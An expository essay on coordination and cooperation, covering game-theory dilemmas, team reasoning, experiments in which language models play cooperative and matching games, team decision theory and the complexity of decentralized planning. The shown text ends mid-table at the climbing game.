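A complete altruist can no longer simply contribute, because its 10 points are wasted if only one other player contributes or if all three others do. The players have to decide which of them will stay out. Selfish players will also disagree about who that should be, because the one who stays out ends with 25 points and the contributors with 15. Vespa and colleagues avoided a rule like this in their experiment because it would have added a second coordination problem over who cooperates.

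If the project needs all four contributions, the players no longer have to settle who stays out, but they still need to trust one another. Skyrms finds this structure in David Hume's story of neighbours draining a shared meadow, where one person's failure ends the project. Hume thought two neighbours could manage it but a thousand could not.

### CoopEval

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether changing the rules of a dilemma leads language models to cooperate. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model, all from 2024 or 2025 and since surpassed by newer models. Every combination of models played three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions. Every prompt told the model to maximise its own points, and the actions had neutral labels.

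The four dilemmas were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to put more money into a partner's business while the partner, without seeing that decision, chooses whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the lower one applies to both, and the seller who named it gains 2 points while the other loses 2.

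The argument about totals applies to all four games. In the trust game, investing raises the total from 8 to 20 whatever the partner does, and sharing only moves points between the players. In the traveller's dilemma, the total is twice the lower price, so naming 5, the highest price, can never reduce it.

In the unmodified single-round games, the newer models defected almost every time, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it cooperated only about a fifth of the time. The prompt told the models to pursue their own points, so the newer ones were following instructions. Their defection shows that they had no cooperative habit strong enough to override the instruction, but it isn't evidence about whether they could coordinate.

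Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms, meaning changes to the rules that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. They put the scores on a scale where 0 is what everyone gets if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. They also simulated a population in which users keep switching to better-scoring models:

| Mechanism | What it adds | Average score | After selection |
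|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | The same partners, with an 80 percent chance of another round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, short record | New partners each round, with their recent results shown | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, long record | The same, plus results of the partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | A mediator that acts for players who delegate to it | 0.70 | 1.00 |
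| Contracts | Binding payments that depend on players' actions | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under each of these mechanisms if, where these conditions matter, the record is long enough and further rounds are likely enough. They also note that universal defection remains an equilibrium. So each mechanism gives selfish players a reason to cooperate, but may leave them unsure whether the others will.

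The mechanisms differ in how much of that uncertainty they leave. CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma gives each player 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. If both players sign a contract under which anyone who cooperates receives 2 points from the other, cooperating earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the partner does. Neither player then needs to predict the other's choice. In this game, 81 percent of the contracts that the models proposed made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did. The figure for the public goods game was 94 percent. A good mediator works similarly. It cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for the one who delegates if only one does, so delegating never leaves a player worse off.

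The two highest-scoring mechanisms are therefore the two that can remove the need for trust once they are in place. But the models still had to agree on a contract or mediator, and the experimenters helped by having them vote on proposals. Tewolde and colleagues explain that presenting all the proposals without a vote would have created "a severe coordination problem" if several were similar. The high scores are thus partly due to the voting.

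Repetition relies more on trust, and its results vary a lot between games. On the same scale, the models scored about 0.89 in the repeated trust game and 0.77 in the prisoner's dilemma, but only 0.36 in the traveller's dilemma and 0.33 in the public goods game. The models had the same selfish instruction in every game, so that alone can't explain the difference. Vespa and colleagues' reasoning about groups may explain some of it. With these payoffs and an 80 percent chance of another round, grim trigger is worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma if the partner is at least 25 percent likely to use it, but in the public goods game each of the two partners has to be at least 50 percent likely to use it.

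Poor reasoning is another possible cause. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round of the repeated public goods and traveller's games. They may have expected their partners to defect, hoped to exploit them, or not noticed that lasting cooperation was possible. GPT-4o sometimes worked out which action was best but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable", which is a reasoning mistake rather than a problem of motive or coordination.

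The models' trouble with reputation looks most like a failure to share a convention. A player who sees that a stranger defected needs to know whether that was greed or a deserved punishment, and other strangers will judge the player's own response. Under reputation, the models' reasoning mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58 percent of cases, far more than under the other mechanisms. The models even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that the models may have struggled because they had no way to agree on a social norm for interpreting the records. That seems plausible, but longer records should have made it easier to tell punishment from greed, and scores fell when the models received them, so the models probably had trouble reading the records as well.

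Tewolde and colleagues added a stag hunt as a check, which helps separate failures of motive from failures of coordination. Without any mechanism, the average payoff in the stag hunt was 3.67, and selection raised it to 5.00. In the unmodified dilemmas, selection removed the little cooperation there was. Switching to better-scoring models can fix a coordination failure, because models that coordinate well also get higher payoffs, but it makes a failure of motive worse. It can also leave a population of similar models, which may have learned nothing about dealing with unfamiliar partners.

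A more direct test would let the models talk before a repeated game. Tewolde and colleagues left non-binding talk out of their comparison because it can't change the best action in a single-round dilemma. But in a repeated dilemma it can help players settle on the cooperative equilibrium, as it did for the groups of four people. If talking greatly improved the models' scores in the repeated public goods game while the payoffs stayed the same, trouble coordinating would be the likely cause of the original failure. If talking made no difference, the cause would more likely be motive or poor reasoning.

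## Choosing the same option without communication

The payoffs in the driving game give the players no reason to prefer one side of the road. Hi-Lo is stranger, because standard game theory cannot justify choosing High even though both players plainly do better if they both choose it.

In standard theory, a rational player forms a belief about what the partner will do and then makes the best reply. With Hi-Lo payoffs of 2 and 1, High is the best reply if the partner is more than one-third likely to choose it. But the theory doesn't provide a basis for that belief. A rational partner will choose High if it expects High, which depends on what it thinks the first player expects, and so on without end. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, point out that the same chain of expectations supports Low equally well. So even if both players are rational, and both know it, the theory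 doesn't determine which option they should choose.

A bigger prize for one option doesn't solve the problem. In an example by the economist Michael Bacharach, quoted in *What Is Team Reasoning?*, two people get £100 each if both click on A, £1 each if both click on B, and nothing otherwise. A player should choose A if they are at least about 1 percent confident that their partner will, but the theory doesn't justify even that much confidence. Altruism doesn't help either. Both players in Hi-Lo already get the same payoff in every outcome, so caring about the partner doesn't change the problem.

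Gold and Sugden report that the overwhelming majority of people choose High in experiments, even when the options have neutral names. *Focal Points and Payoff Information* reports that people are also good at pure matching when the names of the options give them something to go by.

### Salience, levels and teams

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that players look for a focal point, an option that stands out from the others. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) gives the example of two people who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. Random choices would match once in a hundred tries, but people often settle on 1, 50 or 100. An option can stand out because it is the only one with or without some property, or because it lies in the middle or at an extreme.

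All three favourites in the example stand out, but two players choosing among them at random would match only a third of the time, so they also need to agree on which kind of prominence counts. Standing out is also not by itself a reason to choose something. A rational player will name 1 only if it expects its partner to name 1, which brings back the endless chain of expectations.

In cognitive hierarchy theory, people reason only a few steps about what others will do. A level-0 player follows an impulse, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level-0 players, and a level-2 player makes the best reply to the levels below. If level-0 drivers choose left just 55 percent of the time, every driver above level 0 will choose left. In Hi-Lo, if level-0 players toss a coin, High is worth an average of 1 point to a level-1 player and Low is worth half a point, so everyone above level 0 chooses High.

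These predictions depend heavily on what level-0 players do. If more than two-thirds of them chose Low because they liked its label, players at every higher level would also choose Low and get the worse result. Gold and Sugden have a different objection. They find it unsatisfactory to explain success in such a simple game by assuming that players reason imperfectly.

Bacharach and the economist Robert Sugden proposed that players ask a different question. A player who asks "What should I do?" needs a prediction about the partner. One who asks "What should we do?" can compare the four combinations of choices directly, see that High and High is best, and do its part. Gold and Sugden set out the premises of this team reasoning:

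- The player belongs to a group.
- Every member identifies with the group, which means treating it as a single agent with one objective.
- Every member wants the group's payoff to be as high as possible.
- One combination of actions gives a higher group payoff than any other.

The last three must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The player can then conclude that it should do its part in the best combination. This conclusion isn't conditional on its partner doing the same, so the chain of expectations never starts.

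Bacharach and Sugden differ over how someone comes to reason like this. Bacharach thinks it depends on whether the player frames the game in terms of "we", much as one drawing can look like a duck or a rabbit. Hi-Lo usually prompts this framing, and the prisoner's dilemma does so less reliably. Sugden treats team reasoning as a commitment that takes effect only when a player has reason to believe that the others share it. The difference matters little in Hi-Lo but more in the network version of the prisoner's dilemma, where even a lone cooperator shortens the pair's total delay. Bacharach's team reasoner would therefore cooperate there even if it were almost certain that the other user would defect, but Sugden's would not.

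Team reasoning also doesn't fully explain pure matching, because it needs a single best combination of choices and pure matching doesn't have one. Gold and Sugden leave that case open. A natural extension is for the team to look for the best rule, such as "take the odd one out", and to prefer rules that single out one option. Team reasoning would then explain why a focal point gives players a reason to choose it. Its predictions would also differ from those of cognitive hierarchy theory, since a team reasoner might choose the odd one out even if hardly anyone would pick it on impulse.

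Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, compared team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory in experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Participants chose an option under the "pick" instruction, guessed what another participant would choose under "guess", and tried to choose the same option as a partner under "coordinate". If people coordinate by predicting one another's inclinations, their answers under "coordinate" should look much like their guesses. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory, so people may use both methods, depending on the question and who is answering.

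A simpler explanation of why people choose High is that they make the best reply to a partner who chooses at random. *Focal points revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) used games designed to separate this explanation from team reasoning, and the results did not fit the simpler one.

### Measuring agreement

To compare groups, these researchers use the coordination index, which is the probability that two different players drawn at random from a group chose the same option. If n players took part and m of them chose a particular option, the index is

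CI = Σ m(m − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where the sum runs over all the options.

One of the Nottingham questions offers Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Suppose ten people answer, and six choose Saturday night, two Friday lunchtime, one Sunday night and one Wednesday evening. The six who chose Saturday night form 6 × 5 = 30 matching ordered pairs, the two who chose Friday lunchtime form 2 × 1 = 2, and the other two people match no one. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs in total, so the index is 32/90, or about 0.36.

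Random choice would give an average index of 0.2 with five options and 0.1 with ten. Aharon and colleagues therefore multiply the index by the number of options, so random choice averages 1 however long the list is. The ten people above score 1.78 on this normalised scale, where the maximum for five options is 5.

The index measures only how similar the answers are. Under "pick", nobody is trying to match anyone else, so a high score there may just mean that the group has similar tastes.

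### Language models on the same questions

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 language models the 14 questions from each city and compared their answers with those of the roughly 50 original participants. They ran each question 90 times, 30 in each of three shuffled orders. Their main analysis covers seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. None is close to the strongest models of late 2026. The standard prompt for "guess" and "coordinate" described the partner as another language model. The "culture" variant instructed the model to decide as a person from the relevant city would.

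The average normalised scores for people and for two of the model families were:

| City and instruction | People | Llama | Llama, culture prompt | Qwen | Qwen, culture prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 2.58 | 1.82 | 3.00 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.59 | 1.92 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 2.48 | 1.99 | 2.47 |
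| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.47 | 2.11 | 2.58 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.66 | 2.14 | 2.31 |

With the standard prompt, both model families matched or beat people on most rows, but much of the models' agreement came from giving similar answers even when they had no reason to match. Asking participants to coordinate instead of just pick raised people's scores by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, while neither model family gained more than 0.3 in either city. People seem to drop their personal preferences when they need to match.

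Such habits are less useful with an unfamiliar partner. When Aharon and colleagues pooled the answers of all seven models, the models remained competitive with people in Amsterdam, but people clearly beat them in Nottingham under "guess" and "coordinate". Models match others in their own family better than those in different families, so a score from a single family probably overstates how well a model would do with an unfamiliar partner.

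On the Nottingham questions where people did best, the models coordinated less well. People overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people favoured Florida by a wide margin. The models tended to choose whichever option came first, which fails when the partner sees the list in a different order. From a list of prizes, people chose money and scored 4.33, while the models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. From a list of years, people tended to choose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime.

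1979 is a reasonable choice if the partner is a model that thinks the same way, but a poor one if the partner is human. The scores in the table can mislead in the human case because they measure agreement only within each group. When a prompt told the models to choose the option most unlike the others, they almost always chose Ontario, the only Canadian entry, and scored 2.86 under "coordinate". People scored 2.88 on the same question, mostly by choosing Florida. A person paired with a model would usually have failed, even though the two groups had nearly identical scores.

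Aharon and colleagues mixed people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B. Under "coordinate", the mixed group's index was lower than that of the people alone, by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. The culture prompt reduced these differences to 0.09 and 0.49.

That prompt also raised agreement among the models, enough for the pooled group to match or beat people in both cities. On the question about times of the week, it brought their score to 4.74 out of 5 because nearly all of them chose Saturday night. It did not improve their score on the question about Florida. The reason for the improvement is uncertain because the prompt both added a cultural hint and changed the partner from another language model to a human from the city. A fairer test would change the partner and the cultural hint separately.

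Aharon and colleagues ran the two GPT-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and found that extra effort brought no clear gain and sometimes lowered the score. The larger model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first item of a shuffled list. At high effort with the culture prompt, it often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the English football league, instead of 2000. These results roughly fit the theory. Best-reply reasoning does not single out an option in pure matching, so further thought can produce more reasons for more options, and a clever reason helps only if the partner finds it too.

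### Copies of one model

A model that knows its partner is a copy of itself has an extra clue, because the copy will probably reason the same way. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing against copies of themselves. The copies played about 53,000 single-round games without communicating. Two of the models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, were commercial, and the rest were open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

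The scores run from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy. This equilibrium is easy to beat in a matching game. In the driving game, each driver picks a side by tossing a coin. In Hi-Lo, each player chooses High with probability one-third and earns only two-thirds of a point on average. A pair that always chose Low would score 0.25, so a score above 0 doesn't mean that the players have found the best option.

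In two-player games, almost every model beat the baseline on average at almost every size, from 2 actions to 10. Gemini got the best joint result in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 scored between 0.86 and 1 in four types, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, public goods and Battle of the Sexes. Scores in the prisoner's dilemma and public goods are weak evidence about coordination. Each model was told to maximise its own reward, so a high score in these two games means that it cooperated anyway, perhaps because it expected its copy to do the same.

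As in Narrow Tunnel, being copies puts players at a disadvantage when they have to choose differently, and several of the open-weight models scored below −0.5 in such games. If all mismatches have the same payoff, two players who follow the same strategy and randomise independently can't beat the baseline. Yet GPT-5.6 scored at least 0.86, so its copies must have used some difference between their positions, possibly that one was Player 1 and the other Player 2.

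Teams did much worse. Sinishaw and colleagues formed two teams of two or three agents, and in the coordination version both teams earned more when a similar share of each team chose each action. With two actions, the two best models each scored only 0.13 in this game, and eight of the 11 models fell below the baseline. With three actions, one of those two models dropped to −0.12, and most models were below the baseline in nearly every type of team game.

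Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that the agents had too many possibilities to consider. A team of three can divide itself between two actions in 4 ways and among three actions in 10. But if every copy chose the same action, the two teams' shares would be identical however many agents there were. The poor scores therefore suggest that these small models made little use of knowing they were copies. The two commercial models might have done better, but they were too expensive to run in the team games.

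### Learning from earlier rounds

Players who meet repeatedly can use their own history to tell options apart. The economists Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller showed in 1990 how to do this when players start in identical positions and have no shared names for their actions. (Other-play, a method for training agents to meet strangers, also rules out reliance on arbitrary names.) Players in this situation have to choose at random at first. Once they happen to match, they can repeat that choice, because the earlier success distinguishes it from the other options.

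A failed attempt can also help players coordinate. Suppose two players have to meet at one of three identical places, and they go to different ones in the first round. The place neither visited is now unique, so both can go there next. With only two places, a failure leaves no unique place. The players then meet in the next round only if exactly one of them switches, which happens at most half the time if both use the same strategy. They therefore need 2 rounds on average with two places, but only about 1.67 with three.

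Populations can develop conventions in a similar way, even when partners keep changing. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a naming game with 24 copies of a language model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they differed. Agents saw a record of their last five interactions, but they were not told about a wider population and earned nothing for general agreement.

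The populations still agreed on one letter. Three of the four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so by about round 15, while Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Populations also reached agreement with 200 agents, and with all 26 letters to choose from.

In a version with two letters, Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 initially kept their letter after 99.4 percent of matches and switched after 97.3 percent of mismatches. This works when partners keep changing, because agents using the more common letter match more often, so more agents adopt it. It would work badly for a fixed pair, since both players would switch and mismatch again. With the probabilities that Ashery and colleagues report, a pair would match only about 5 percent of the time in the round after its first mismatch, compared with the 50 percent that Crawford and Haller's players could achieve. After a second mismatch, the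 agents' choices became less predictable, which would raise the pair's chance of matching to about 53 percent.

Bias as well as chance determined which letter won. Llama 3.1 showed no clear preference between Q and M in its first choice, but by the third interaction it chose M about 56 percent of the time, and its populations tended to settle on M. Testing one agent on its first choice would have missed this bias. The bias also affected how easily a convention could change. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the rival letter. The share of these agents needed to convert the population ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which letter was already in use.

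*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) discusses a follow-up by Flint and colleagues that simulated much larger populations using choice probabilities taken from four models. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. *In Search of Machine Normativity* argues that such a regularity no longer counts as a norm, because repeated runs from the same starting conditions can't produce a different result. The favoured letters in the original experiment also varied from model to model, so two populations built on different models could each reach full agreement and still fail to match each other.

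## Acting as a team when members know different things

Focal points and conventions help players choose among equally good options, but they don't help a player who needs a fact that only a partner has. Economists began developing a theory of this problem, called team theory, in the 1950s.

Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, introduced the team as "a particularly simple form of organization". Ui (2008), in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures*, explains that it is simple because its members share the same goal, whereas people in an organisation usually control different actions, know different things and have different goals. In the theory that Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out in their 1972 book *Economic Theory of Teams*, team members still control different actions and know different things. A team is therefore a game with identical payoffs in which each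 player may see something different before acting.

Each member needs a decision rule, which gives an action for everything that member might see. The theory is about choosing the combination of rules with the highest expected payoff and choosing what the members should find out. *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* treats these two choices together as the theory's central problem.

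### Two managers and one warehouse

Suppose two branch managers order stock from the same warehouse. Let x1 be the amount by which this week's demand at the first branch differs from its usual level, and a1 the amount by which the first manager's order differs from usual. For the second branch, the same quantities are x2 and a2. The firm's payoff is

−(a1 − x1)² − (a2 − x2)² − 2q·a1·a2.

The first two terms penalise each manager for missing local demand. If q is positive, the last term rewards the managers for moving in opposite directions and penalises them for moving in the same direction, because the warehouse runs short when both order more and fills up when both order less.

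Each manager sees only the local x. The two x's are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r. A manager who sees x1 therefore expects the other branch's demand to have changed by r·x1 on average.

Suppose the first manager knows the second manager's rule. After seeing x1, the first manager does best when a small change in a1 no longer affects the expected payoff:

−2(a1 − x1) − 2q·E[a2 | x1] = 0, so a1 = x1 − q·E[a2 | x1].

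Here E[a2 | x1] is the order that the first manager expects from the second. Now suppose that each manager orders a fixed multiple b of the local change, so that a2 = b·x2. The first manager then expects the second to order b·r·x1. Substituting this gives b = 1 − qrb, and therefore

a = x/(1 + qr).

With q = r = 0.5, each manager should order 80 percent of the local change in demand. Two managers who both use the multiple b have an expected payoff of −2(1 − b)² − 2qr·b². This is −0.4 under the team rule, where b is 0.8, and −0.5 if they ignore each other and follow local demand, where b is 1.

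If the managers share what they see, the first should order (x1 − q·x2)/(1 − q²), and the second should use the same formula with x1 and x2 swapped. The expected payoff is then 2q(q − r)/(1 − q²), which is 0 here. Taking the partner into account therefore raises the expected payoff by 0.1, and communicating raises it by a further 0.4.

The team rule lowers the payoff in some weeks. If demand rises by 1 at one branch and falls by 1 at the other, managers who ignore each other earn 1, those who follow the team rule earn 0.56, and those who have talked earn 2. But demand moves in the same direction at both branches in two weeks out of three, and when it rises by 1 at both, the team rule raises the payoff from −1 to −0.72. Talking raises it only slightly further, to −0.67.

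The correlation determines which of the two skills matters. With q still at 0.5, the expected payoffs are:

| Correlation r | Ignoring each other | Team rule | Sharing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.67 | −0.67 |

If demand at the two branches is uncorrelated, a manager can't infer the other branch's demand from their own, so only communication helps. If it is perfectly correlated, each manager already knows the other's demand, and the whole gain comes from allowing for the other's order. A test designer could measure the two skills separately by varying the correlation.

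The payoff is much less useful for measuring how deeply a manager reasons. A manager who assumes that the other manager follows local demand (a level-1 player in cognitive hierarchy theory) orders 75 percent of the local change. If both managers do this, they earn about −0.406, almost as much as under the team rule.

A good score also doesn't prove that either manager thought about the other, because head office could have worked out the 80 percent rule and given it to both. An AI agent could learn the rule through training without having theory of mind, the ability to infer what another agent knows, believes or intends.

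Ui notes that more information never makes a team worse off, though it can hurt players with different goals. But it can matter whether team members receive the same information. Suppose both branches face the same change in demand, which nobody can observe exactly. The firm can send both managers the same imperfect forecast or give each a separate forecast of equal accuracy. A shared forecast makes it easier for the managers to match their orders, while separate forecasts make it less likely that both make the same mistake.

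Ui credits the economist Crémer with showing that a team does better with a shared forecast when its members' actions should reinforce each other, and with separate forecasts when those actions should offset each other. By Ui's formula, if forecast errors vary as much as demand, separate forecasts are worth 20 percent more than a shared one at q = 0.5. At q = −0.5, where the firm rewards orders that move together, the shared forecast is worth 50 percent more.

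### Rules that no member can improve alone

The derivation of the 80 percent rule only required each manager's rule to be the best reply to the other's, which makes the two rules an equilibrium but not necessarily the best plan for the team. Ho and Chu (1972), in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, call such rules "member-by-member optimal" and point out that the best plan must have this property but worse plans can have it too. In Hi-Lo, for example, neither player can improve on Low and Low by changing only their own choice, even though High and High is better for both.

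In a 1962 paper, Radner showed when the two coincide. In Ui's restatement, the result holds when the payoff is a concave and differentiable function of the members' actions and some technical conditions are met. Concave means that averaging two plans gives a payoff at least as high as the average of their payoffs, so the payoff surface is like a single hill. Differentiable means that the hill has no creases. A climber on such a hill who can't get higher by going north, south, east or west must be at the top.

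Radner also showed that the best rules are unique and linear if the payoff is quadratic with a single peak and fixed coefficients, and if the unknown quantities and the members' observations are jointly normal. The warehouse problem meets these conditions when q is between −1 and 1. So the 80 percent rule is better than any other pair of rules the managers could use without communicating, however complicated.

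A team can get stuck below its best possible payoff if the payoff function has creases, where its slope changes abruptly. Suppose two people are lifting a table and their payoff is the height of the lower end, up to some limit. This payoff is concave, but if both ends are at the same low height, neither person can increase it by lifting alone.

A team can also get stuck when the payoff isn't concave. If q is 2 and r is still 0.5, each manager following the formula orders half of the local change, and neither can improve on this alone. But if they agree that the first will always order 10 more than the formula gives and the second 10 less, their expected payoff rises by 200. The reward for moving in opposite directions now outweighs the penalty for missing local demand. Swapping the roles would work equally well, so the managers face the same problem as the agents in Narrow Tunnel.

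### When an action is also a message

In the warehouse problem, one manager's order doesn't affect what the other sees, but in many tasks members' actions change what their teammates observe. Ho and Chu proved that linear rules are still best in the quadratic and normal case if a member whose observations depend on a teammate's action also knows everything the teammate knew. The member can then work out the action from the agreed rule, and so learns nothing new from it.

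*A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (Witsenhausen, 1968) shows what can happen when this condition fails. The first member of a two-person team sees a random number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and can shift it by any amount. The second member sees the shifted number with added noise of variance 1 and guesses the shifted number. The team's penalty is k² times the square of the shift, plus the square of the error in the guess.

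The costs are quadratic and the initial number and the noise are normal, and people sometimes conjectured that linear rules must be best for such problems. In the usual test case, σ is 5 and k is 0.2. Witsenhausen's formulas give these expected costs, assuming that the second member always makes the best guess:

| First member's rule | Cost of shifting | Cost of error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the number alone | 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
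| Set it to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Best linear rule: multiply it by 0.958 | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Move it to 5 if positive, −5 if negative | 0.404 | Almost 0 | 0.404 |

A linear rule can only stretch or shrink the whole range of numbers. If the range stays wide, noise makes the second member's guess inaccurate, and if the first member shrinks it to almost nothing, the shifts incur a large penalty. The two-point rule leaves a wide gap between 5 and −5, so the second member can almost always tell which number it is. *Joint Communication and Control* (2024) describes this as clearer communication, because the first member's signals are easier to tell apart.

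Witsenhausen noted that rounding the number to more than two levels can do better still. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous, 2025) compares numerical solutions, the best of which have a cost of about 0.17.

Still, neither member can improve on the best linear plan alone, because the best reply to a linear rule in this game is another linear rule. If the first member switches to the two-point rule while the second keeps its old guessing rule, the team's loss rises from 0.96 to about 1.37. The two-point rule is a convention, so both members have to adopt it together.

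*The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) works out exactly when linear rules are best. They are best at every value of k if σ is at most 0.5. If σ is 5, they are best only when k is at least about 1.98, nearly ten times its value in the test case. When linear rules aren't best, the first member's best rule is so irregular that no finite formula built from polynomials, exponentials and logarithms can express it exactly. Simple rules may still come very close.

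Linear rules can be far more costly in related problems. Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, studied one version with bounded noise and another with an adversary who chooses the disturbance. In both, rounding rules can beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor. Grover and Sahai also argue that the core difficulty remains even if the members have a separate channel for messages. (A channel that carried the number perfectly would reduce the cost to zero, since the first member could leave the number alone and report it.)

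Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, extended the problem to a chain of members. Each member except the last both adjusts the number and affects what the next one sees, and no member receives earlier members' observations. Everyone except the last member must follow a linear rule. As the initial uncertainty grows, the best of these plans ends up performing no better than a plan without signalling. Such a team may gain almost nothing from signalling, even though its members can see the effects of one another's actions.

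### The cost of finding the best plan

The warehouse problem reduces to a simple equation because its payoffs and probabilities have a convenient form. Team problems are generally much harder. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* cites a proof by Tsitsiklis and Athans that even problems in which each member acts only once are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

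Dec-POMDPs, in which a team with a shared reward acts over many steps, are harder still. The planning problem is to decide whether the team has a plan that earns at least a given amount. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) proved that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents and a finite number of steps. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in exponential time, meaning time that may grow exponentially with the size of the problem's description. A NEXP-complete problem is in this class and is at least as hard as any other problem in it.

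The number of possible policies grows extremely quickly with the number of steps. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each step and makes one of two observations between steps. Over five steps, its policy must choose an action for each of 31 observation histories. That allows 2³¹ policies, or about 2 billion, and a team of two such agents has about 4.6 billion billion combinations of policies.

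An agent working alone has just as many policies, but it can work backwards from the last step and choose the best action for each history separately. A team can't choose separately, because the best action after one agent's history depends on what its partner would do after each history the partner might have had.

No algorithm can solve every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This follows from the problem being NEXP-complete and from the time hierarchy theorem, which implies that computers can solve some problems in exponential time that they can't solve in polynomial time. For problems known only to be NP-hard, a similar claim would depend on the unproved hypothesis that P and NP are different.

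This result concerns the hardest cases, so it is weak evidence about how hard a typical task is. Cat & Dog is also a Dec-POMDP, and anyone can solve it by hand. An evaluator who attributes a team's low score to the difficulty of planning therefore needs evidence that the particular task is hard.

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2013), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, developed a method that can make planning easier by using what the team members know in common. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) describes the method as first turning the team's problem into one for a single decision-maker. The planner imagines a coordinator who has only this shared knowledge. At each step, the coordinator gives every member a prescription, a list of what to do for each thing the member might know privately. The planner can then work backwards from the last step, as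 for a single agent.

The team doesn't need a real coordinator, because every member has the information the coordinator would have. Each can work out the same prescriptions and follow the one meant for it.

In Cat & Dog, Alice and Bob at first share only their knowledge of the game's rules. The coordinator might tell Alice to turn the lamp on for a cat and leave it off for a dog. Both players know whether the lamp is on, so the coordinator does too. If it is on, the coordinator knows the animal is a cat and tells Bob to guess "cat".

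The method can require a lot of computation because the coordinator chooses among whole prescriptions at each step. A member with five possible actions and ten possible pieces of private information has 5¹⁰ possible prescriptions, or nearly 10 million. Two such members have about 95 trillion combinations. The planner must also track what the coordinator would believe about the state of the world and each member's private information.

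The method is less useful when members share little information. If they learn nothing in common along the way, the coordinator has to choose the whole plan at the start, which is no easier than solving the original problem.

Team theory assumes throughout that members can agree on their rules beforehand. Ho and Chu let one member deduce another's action because "the team can agree in advance" on the rule behind it. Using the imaginary coordinator requires a similar agreement, because the two lamp codes in Cat & Dog are equally good.

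Witsenhausen's test case also has two equally good linear plans, each with an expected cost of 0.96. In one, the first member leaves the number almost unchanged and the second guesses close to what they see. In the other, the first member shrinks the number almost to zero and the second always guesses close to zero. If the first member follows the first plan and the second member follows the second plan, the expected cost rises to about 21.

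## Learning a joint strategy and meeting an unfamiliar partner

Unlike team members in team theory, agents trained by reinforcement learning don't start with an agreed plan. They have to find one while their teammates' behavior is still changing, and they may settle on a poor one. Even an excellent plan may work only among agents that trained together.

### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, showed how a team can miss its best plan, using a small game that they call the climbing game. Two players choose at the same time, and both receive the number in the cell:

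| | A | B | C |
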